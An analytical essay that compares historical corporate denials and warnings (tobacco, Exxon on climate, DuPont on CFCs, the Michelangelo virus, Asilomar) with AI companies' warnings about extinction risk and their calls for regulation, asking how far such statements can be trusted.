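The denials lasted for decades. On 14 April 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told a congressional subcommittee under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Philip Morris defended that position the same year before a federal advisory committee on drug abuse. According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris documents, the company argued that scientists did not agree on what addiction meant and that a drug had to intoxicate people to count as addictive, which cigarettes do not do.

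The same study found some real doubt inside Philip Morris, where slides from 1995 described nicotine as only one of several causes of smoking, along with psychological and social ones. But a scientist can doubt that nicotine fully explains smoking and still know that smokers find it very hard to stop. The Justice Department investigated whether the seven executives had committed perjury and charged none of them. It is difficult to prove that someone lied about what he believes, especially when he can choose his own definition of "addictive".

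The US government had more success against the companies themselves. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled after a nine-month trial that the main cigarette makers had broken a law against racketeering. She found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about disease, addiction and cigarette design, and had sold their product "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success". The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that an earlier appeals court ruling prevented her from imposing large financial penalties. Higher courts left most of her decision in place.

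### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Exxon's scientists began warning its managers about global warming in 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) checked how accurate the company's forecasts were. It reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by the company's researchers, and found 16 projections of temperature over time in 12 documents dated 1977 to 2003. The company's scientists produced 12 of these projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

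Supran and his colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019. They made a second comparison that allowed for errors about future emissions, because a scientist could judge correctly how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide but still predict too much warming by expecting people to burn more coal than they did. A projection passed if it differed from the real trend by no more than the margin of error.

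Ten of the 16 projections (63%) passed the first comparison. Several of the 16 came from the same graph and differed only in the emissions they assumed. If each graph or table is counted once, ten of 12 (83%) passed. The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government scientists were predicting.

Vague forecasts pass this kind of test more easily, because a wide margin of error covers more outcomes. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, which gives a perfect forecast 100% and a forecast of no warming zero. The projections averaged 67%. NASA scientist James Hansen's three scenarios, presented to Congress in 1988 and probably the most famous climate forecasts of the period, scored between 38% and 66%.

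One of the graphs from this work was part of a 1982 briefing that Exxon marked as proprietary and circulated widely among its managers. In 1999, however, the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation", according to CBS News.

Two of the three researchers had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, so they had an interest of their own, which they disclosed. Anyone can repeat their comparison, because the company's projections and the temperature records are public.

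### Research papers and advertisements

In an earlier study, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) measured how far Exxon's publicity differed from its research. They classified 187 documents by their position on whether climate change is real and caused by people. Many scientists had been unsure in the 1980s, so they counted doubts that the world was warming against the company only from 1990, and doubts that people were the cause only from 1995, the years in which the UN's climate panel first reached each conclusion.

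Among the company's documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed papers and 80% of the internal documents accepted human-caused climate change. Only 12% of its "advertorials" (paid advertisements written like opinion articles) did so, while 81% expressed doubt. The advertorials ran in the *New York Times*, which had far more readers than climate journals did.

ExxonMobil has disputed the study ever since. Its vice president Vijay Swarup made two main objections in a 2020 reply in the same journal, according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*. The first was that most of the advertisements were Mobil's while the internal research was Exxon's, and the two were separate companies until 1999. The second was that the study covered a tiny share of Mobil's advertisements, "cherry-picked" by the campaign group Greenpeace.

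The first objection is serious, because a company cannot contradict research it has never seen. *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) answers it with a 1983 Mobil report. The report described the science as still uncertain, but explained how burning fossil fuels could warm the planet and flood coastal cities. It also warned that public concern might lead to "restrictions on fossil fuel and land use". Mobil therefore knew of both the possible danger and the threat to its business years before it ran the advertisements.

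To answer the second objection, Supran and Oreskes searched the newspaper's archive for an addendum to their study and examined 1,448 advertisements. Only 39 from 1989 to 2004 took a position on whether people were warming the planet, and 28 of them, or 72%, expressed doubt. That is somewhat less than the original 81%, but the finding is much the same. Some of the doubt also came from the merged company, ExxonMobil, which complained in a 2000 advertisement that a US government report on climate relied "on unreliable models".

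Each side has pointed out the other's funding. A Rockefeller charity helped pay for the 2017 study, and ExxonMobil paid for a critical review that Swarup cited without mentioning the payment. Readers don't have to trust either side, because they can read the advertisements themselves.

After the 2023 study, ExxonMobil spokesman Todd Spitler said the company's understanding had developed "along with that of the broader scientific community" and pointed to its more than 50 peer-reviewed papers, Scientific American reported. He also said critics had misrepresented "well intended, internal policy debates" as disinformation, according to Michigan Public (2023). His account of the science agrees with the study, which found that Exxon knew as much as outside scientists, not more, but it does not explain why the company told newspaper readers something different. Exxon won a 2019 trial in New York,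 but the case was about whether it had misled investors over how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules.

### What carries over to AI

Both histories support listening to a company's technical staff, because Rodgman was right about cigarettes and Exxon's modellers were right about the climate. But someone who ignored both companies and followed independent scientists would also have been right, except about nicotine. AI companies have a bigger knowledge advantage over outsiders about their unreleased models than the tobacco and oil companies had about these dangers, so their staff's reports of test results deserve at least as much attention as the work of Exxon's modellers.

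In both industries the companies' public statements followed their financial interest, even when a company admitted the danger. In 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the big cigarette makers, admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer. By then the admission was in its interest, because it was part of a deal to settle lawsuits by 22 states.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) cites the tobacco and oil industries to argue that people in the AI industry will play down AI's dangers, because he thinks they fear that any concession could bring regulation, slower progress or an outright ban. His argument fairly accurately describes Jensen Huang and other executives who dismiss the danger. But in 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI, whereas the heads of the three largest cigarette makers did not sign the 1957 finding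 on lung cancer.

Critics of the warnings can reply that AI companies benefit from alarm, so Altman and Amodei are serving their companies' interests just as the cigarette makers served theirs. That may be true, but the tobacco and oil cases aren't evidence for it. In 1954 it was clear that a cigarette maker would lose sales if smokers believed its product caused cancer, but people still dispute whether an AI company gains or loses by talking about extinction. It is circular to infer the company's interest from its warnings and then use that interest to explain them.

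The tobacco and oil cases may also make companies look more dishonest than they usually are. Researchers know so much about these two industries because people sued them or investigated them for deception. A company that found a danger and quietly fixed it would have given nobody a reason to demand its files. The two cases prove that companies can hide what they know for decades, but they can't be used to estimate how often companies do so.

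AI differs from these industries most in the kind of harm. By the 1950s, doctors could count the smokers who had died of lung cancer and compare them with people who had never smoked. Nobody can count deaths from an AI that escaped human control. Exxon's case is closer to AI because its scientists were also making a forecast. In 1982 they wrote that there was no unambiguous evidence of warming yet, and that nobody was likely to detect it before 1995. But they could calculate the warming from well-understood physics, compare their results with those of other scientists, and check them against measured temperatures every year. No similar calculation gives the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

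### Whether internal documents could settle the question

In May 1994, a few weeks after the seven executives testified, someone anonymously sent thousands of pages of internal papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. He and his colleagues published their analysis in 1995. Lawsuits later forced the cigarette companies to release millions more pages.

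Those papers settled whether the companies had been honest, decades after doctors had established that smoking causes cancer. An AI company's files could likewise show whether it has been honest. If its executives turned out to have laughed at the risk of extinction in private messages, the view that their warnings are advertising would be much stronger. If they had seen alarming test results and published only reassuring ones, that would support the view that insiders say too little. The messages that have emerged from OpenAI's early years contain little evidence of either kind, but they are a small selection from one company.

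Internal documents can also reveal why a company supports a policy. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company. According to the article, the document shows that the industry knew its voluntary agreements on marketing and labelling didn't work. Tobacco companies promoted them anyway, to head off laws and gain access to ministers. Outsiders can't tell from such an agreement alone whether a company is sincere. The White House accord that AI executives signed in September 2026 is also voluntary, and what they wrote to colleagues about it would be better evidence of their intentions than the accord.

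Exxon's files contained a forecast that later researchers could check against forty years of temperatures. An AI company's records of what its models have done might change many people's guesses about whether AI will kill everyone, but they could not prove it either way.

Files can also be incomplete. In a passage quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, Kessler found that tobacco lawyers had drawn up policies for destroying documents and had made baseless claims of legal privilege to withhold others. AI companies' lawyers know this history and have good reason to tell staff to be careful about what they write down. Finding nothing damaging in a company's files would therefore be only modest evidence of honesty.

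The public also had to wait a long time for these files. The tobacco papers came out about forty years after Teague's review, and Exxon's first warnings stayed hidden for nearly as long, until reporters uncovered them in 2015. Elon Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's early emails public about nine years after they were written, which is still too slow for anyone worried about the next model. Outside evaluators with access to a company's records could report within weeks, if the company let them publish.

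Researchers could make part of the comparison without leaked documents. Exxon's scientists published their papers openly, so in the 1990s anyone could have compared them with the company's advertisements. Researchers could classify AI companies' technical reports, executives' essays, investor filings and commercials in the same way. Exxon expressed more doubt in documents that more people would read. The AI companies seem to vary their message by the type of audience rather than its size, since Amodei's public essays discuss the danger far more than Anthropic's prospectus or the industry's commercials do.

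## Industries that warned of a danger or asked for regulation

AI executives often warn of danger and ask for rules, whereas cigarette makers and Exxon denied dangers that their own scientists had described. Closer precedents are companies and scientists that warned about their own field or supported limits on it. DuPont called for limits on a chemical it made, Philip Morris backed a law to regulate cigarettes, an antivirus company warned of a computer virus, and molecular biologists paused some of their own experiments.

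### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which breaks down the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. DuPont, which sold CFCs under the name Freon, had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

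DuPont at first resisted regulation of CFCs. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), the company asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better evidence, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research found a significant threat to health or the environment. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, quotes the company's chairman as calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale" in 1975.

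Johnson Wax, which bought CFCs for its spray cans, announced in 1975 that it would stop using them. Other large firms followed, and the US government later banned most of the remaining aerosol uses. This left American CFC makers with more factories than they needed, and for over a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. In the early 1980s scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss and the Reagan administration showed little interest in further rules. DuPont then stopped paying for research into substitutes.

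In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effect of rising CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. DuPont announced its support for international limits in September 1986. A year later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production by 2000.

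Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont was mainly pursuing profit. CFCs had become a poor business. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and it expected few competitors to be able to make them. Customers would not pay that price while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes. It hoped that one family of substitutes could meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs. At five times the price, selling 40% as much would double its revenue (0.4 × 5 = 2), though the substitutes also cost more to make.

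DuPont said it had followed the science, and the events of March 1988 support this. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts in CFC emissions. In mid-March an international panel that included McFarland reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The substitutes had not become more profitable in those 20 days, so the new evidence explains the timing much better than the hope of profit.

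But DuPont's officials also knew that the panel's report would soon bring stricter rules, and Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had in effect chosen substitutes in 1986. One of its vice-presidents also wanted DuPont to announce first and get most of the public credit. The expiry of the CFC patents and changes of management are weaker explanations. In *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, Brigitte Smith (1998) dates the expiry to the 1940s, far too early to explain a change in 1986, and finds that changes of management did not cause the changes in strategy.

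Neither profit nor science alone is enough to make a company support regulation. DuPont had known about expensive substitutes for CFCs since the late 1970s but set them aside until 1986, when the ozone hole and the threat of strict US rules gave it a reason to return to them. Exxon also had good climate science, but spent years casting doubt on it in public. Accepting the evidence cost DuPont much less because it had something else to sell.

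DuPont stood to gain from the treaty, but that was not a good reason to oppose it, because the danger was real and the treaty worked. Governments strengthened it in 1990 to end CFC production entirely. In their 2022 assessment, scientists working for the United Nations expected ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, Pielke counts the response to ozone depletion as a success.

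DuPont also gained less than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits from the restricted supply of CFCs and limited some of the substitutes, which also harmed ozone, though less than CFCs did. Electronics companies, DuPont's most profitable remaining customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for its new chemicals. The main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, that could not make the substitutes.

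### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, was among the companies that fought the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the agency that power. Corporate Research Project's *Altria and Philip Morris International* records that the company had admitted in 1999 that smoking causes cancer and supported some federal regulation. In June 2009 Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco through a bill that opponents called the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris supported the bill, while its main rivals, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed it.

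Philip Morris sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, so it had the most to gain from a market that stayed as it was. Limits on advertising harm companies trying to win smokers away from its Marlboro brand more than they harm Marlboro. The law also required the FDA's permission for any cigarette that was not on sale by 15 February 2007, and the agency did not authorise any new ones until 2013. The first two were Lorillard products, so the rule did not protect only Philip Morris. Companies paid for the FDA's work in proportion to their market share, which made Philip Morris the largest contributor.

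*Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) draws on internal company documents that lawsuits had made public. It found that Philip Morris wanted regulation partly to repair its poor reputation, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. It warned that smokers might assume government oversight had made cigarettes safer, and that regulation might eventually protect the company from lawsuits. According to UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005), the company also planned to divide public health groups and set itself apart from other cigarette makers.

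Anne Landman, writing for a campaign group that monitors corporate publicity, describes a 1998 memo in which Mark Berlind, a tobacco company lawyer, recommended supporting new regulation that would keep the principle that adults may choose to accept the risks of smoking. The 2009 law kept that principle by barring the FDA from banning cigarettes or requiring makers to remove all the nicotine.

Health groups got a lot in return. The law banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes, though not menthol. It also stopped companies from calling cigarettes "light" or "low tar", required larger warnings and gave the FDA power over ingredients. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which had negotiated with Philip Morris, thought the bargain was worthwhile, but Michael Siegel, a tobacco researcher at Boston University, thought health groups had conceded too much. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How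 & Why Philip Morris is Pushing* criticised the proposed rules for giving the company most of what it wanted and splitting its opponents, as it had intended.

Health advocates and Philip Morris, the "Baptists and bootleggers" of Bruce Yandle's theory, had at last negotiated with each other. It is hard to say how much the 2009 tobacco law improved public health. About 21% of American adults smoked in 2009 and about 11% in 2023, but smoking had been declining for decades, and many smokers switched to e-cigarettes. Opposition from Philip Morris's rivals is better evidence that the law had some force. Reynolds and Lorillard sued over its marketing restrictions within months, and Philip Morris did not join them.

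Doctors had established the danger of cigarettes half a century before Philip Morris supported the law, so legislators could learn from its support only that the company expected to do well under the law.

### The Michelangelo virus

Michelangelo was a computer virus that spread on floppy disks. If someone started an infected computer on 6 March, the artist's birthday, the virus overwrote part of the hard disk and made the data on it inaccessible. In early 1992 John McAfee, whose company sold antivirus software, told reporters that the virus might have infected as many as five million computers. By 2 March the estimate seems to have fallen to one million, according to Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us*.

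McAfee later said that reporters had chosen the most dramatic number. He told George Smith, in *The Little Virus That Didn't*, that he had given them a range of 50,000 to five million and invited them to take their pick. Aryeh Goretsky, who worked for him, remembered the lower figure as 5,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee & Michelangelo*. If Goretsky is right, the forecast was hardly wrong, but its upper figure was a thousand times its lower one, too wide a range to give computer owners much help in deciding what to do.

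The estimate came from a study that had found the virus on 15% of computers at 600 sites. The United States alone had about 35 million computers, and 15% of that is 5.25 million. The calculation is valid only if the sites were typical. If they had approached an antivirus company because they already had a virus, their infection rate would have been much higher than average. Charles Rutstein of the International Computer Security Association, a consulting firm, told reporters to expect at most 10,000 infected machines.

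After 6 March, reporters who tried to count the affected computers found only a few thousand. McAfee estimated 10,000. He had assumed that the victims who called him were 5% of the total, so his estimate was based on about 500 calls. Alan Solomon, who ran another antivirus company, estimated 5,000 to 10,000. The figure in the headlines was therefore at least 500 times too high.

Antivirus companies did very well out of the scare. *Software Hard Sell* (Quittner, 1992) reported that the retailer Egghead's antivirus sales rose by 3,000%, and that Norton's rose fivefold. McAfee would not disclose his sales. He said the scare had cost him money, because his staff were busy giving free advice and most people who downloaded his programs never paid. But he also sold licences to large companies for up to $20,000 each, and had recently taken $10 million from venture capitalists who hoped to take his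 company public. It went public later that year and raised $50 million, according to Fortune's *Murder in Belize* (2012).

Defenders of the warnings said that publicity had saved the computers by getting people to remove the virus in time, which would explain the low count on 6 March. The best evidence against this is in *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995). The three worked at IBM, which tracked virus incidents on several hundred thousand computers, and their data showed that Michelangelo was uncommon before the scare. They had expected it to destroy data on about as many computers that day as ordinary hardware failures would. When worried owners checked their machines, they found an older virus, Stoned, about three times as often as Michelangelo.

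The checks did some good, because people removed many other viruses and reported fewer incidents for a few months. IBM was developing its own antivirus technology and could have profited from a larger scare, which makes its reassuring data more credible.

### The Asilomar meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist warned him that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the work.

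In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

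About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the research. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. For riskier work they wanted sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued rules based on these ideas in 1976.

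The scientists who asked for the pause risked losing their lead in a new field to anyone who ignored it. They also drew the attention of politicians. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months, and Congress considered bills to regulate it. Most of the scientists had nothing to sell. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who both signed the 1974 letter, were important exceptions. In November 1974 Stanford applied to patent their method of joining genes, which eventually earned Stanford and the University of California about $255 million. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Alarm about the technique could only make those ventures harder, so their signatures are good evidence of sincerity.

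Critics objected to how the scientists had made the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff wrote in his memoir that it was probably the first time in history that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". The organisers had also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be sued if anyone fell ill, so self-interest played some part in the agreement. Watson, by contrast, came to regard the pause as a mistake.

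Self-regulation became harder once researchers were competing. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to clone the gene for insulin and used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet approved for the purpose. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved kind.

The harms the scientists feared did not occur. NIH researchers tested for one of them in the late 1970s by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The altered bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules over the following years, and in 2008 Berg wrote in *Nature* that scientists had done countless experiments without a reported incident. Precautions cannot explain the lack of reported incidents, because it continued after the NIH had dropped many of its rules. The pause was still reasonable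 in 1974, when nobody had run the tests and waiting delayed research by only a few months.

### How the cases compare with AI

The table also includes the two industries that denied a danger.

| Case | Was the danger real? | Who could verify it? | Did the speaker sell the remedy? | Did rivals bear the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont and CFCs | Yes | Atmospheric scientists | Yes, the substitutes | Mostly small producers |
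| Philip Morris and the 2009 law | Yes | Doctors, decades earlier | No, it went on selling cigarettes | Yes, brands competing with Marlboro |
| Michelangelo | Yes, but far smaller than the headlines | IBM beforehand, anyone after 6 March | Yes, antivirus software | No, computer owners did |
| Asilomar | The feared harms did not occur | Biologists, after several years of tests | No | All researchers shared it |
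| Cigarette makers' denial | Yes | Doctors for cancer, company scientists first for addiction | No | No, smokers did |
| Exxon's denial | Yes | Climate scientists | No | No, the public did |

DuPont and McAfee both sold the remedy for the danger they described, but the danger DuPont described was severe and the one McAfee described was minor. A listener could not have learned this by asking who would profit, but could have learned it from measurements by atmospheric scientists and IBM. The public has some evidence of this kind about AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos, but not about extinction.

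AI companies most resemble DuPont when they ask for industry-wide limits that a technically advanced company could meet most easily. Anthropic already sells a version of its strongest model with added safeguards, much as DuPont planned to sell safer chemicals. But DuPont agreed to stop making the dangerous product, while Dario Amodei wants AI companies to keep developing more powerful models, only more slowly. The public would therefore have to trust that the safeguards keep up with the models.

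The comparison with Philip Morris fits an AI company that wants regulation to improve its reputation while it keeps selling much the same product. It fits OpenAI's 2025 request that the federal government override state AI laws better than it fits Amodei's proposal that states remain free to set stricter ones. Legislators in 2009 could also judge the tobacco bill without relying on any company's account of the danger, whereas legislators today often need AI companies' own test results to know what a rule should cover.

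Anthropic's announcement of Mythos has the most in common with McAfee's warning. Each company described a threat to computers, offered a product that could protect customers, and sold shares to the public later the same year. But McAfee refused to give a reporter a sample of the virus and was reluctant to name the companies it had hit, while Anthropic let outsiders test its model and published details of some of the flaws it found. McAfee also had no control over whether the virus existed, whereas an AI company that fears its next model can decide not to build it. McAfee's forecast was easier to test than warnings of extinction because everyone knew when to check it.

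Asilomar is the best precedent for people who warn about their own work before it has hurt anyone. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model until January 2027 is a little like the biologists' pause, since Amodei said that no incident had caused it. But the biologists paused together, and many of them depended on the NIH, which could withhold grants from anyone who broke its rules. AI companies get their money from customers and investors who want them to move quickly, and no public funder can hold them back. Chargaff's joke about arsonists forming their own fire brigade applies to both groups, but AI companies have far more money at stake in how strict the rules are.

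These cases cannot show how likely a company's warning is to be true. Four of the six dangers in the table were real and severe, but two of those four involve cigarettes, and a different choice of examples could produce almost any proportion. To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to list every industry that warned about its own product over some period, including those whose warnings have been forgotten. Even then, some cases would be hard to classify, because a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can later look like a false alarm.
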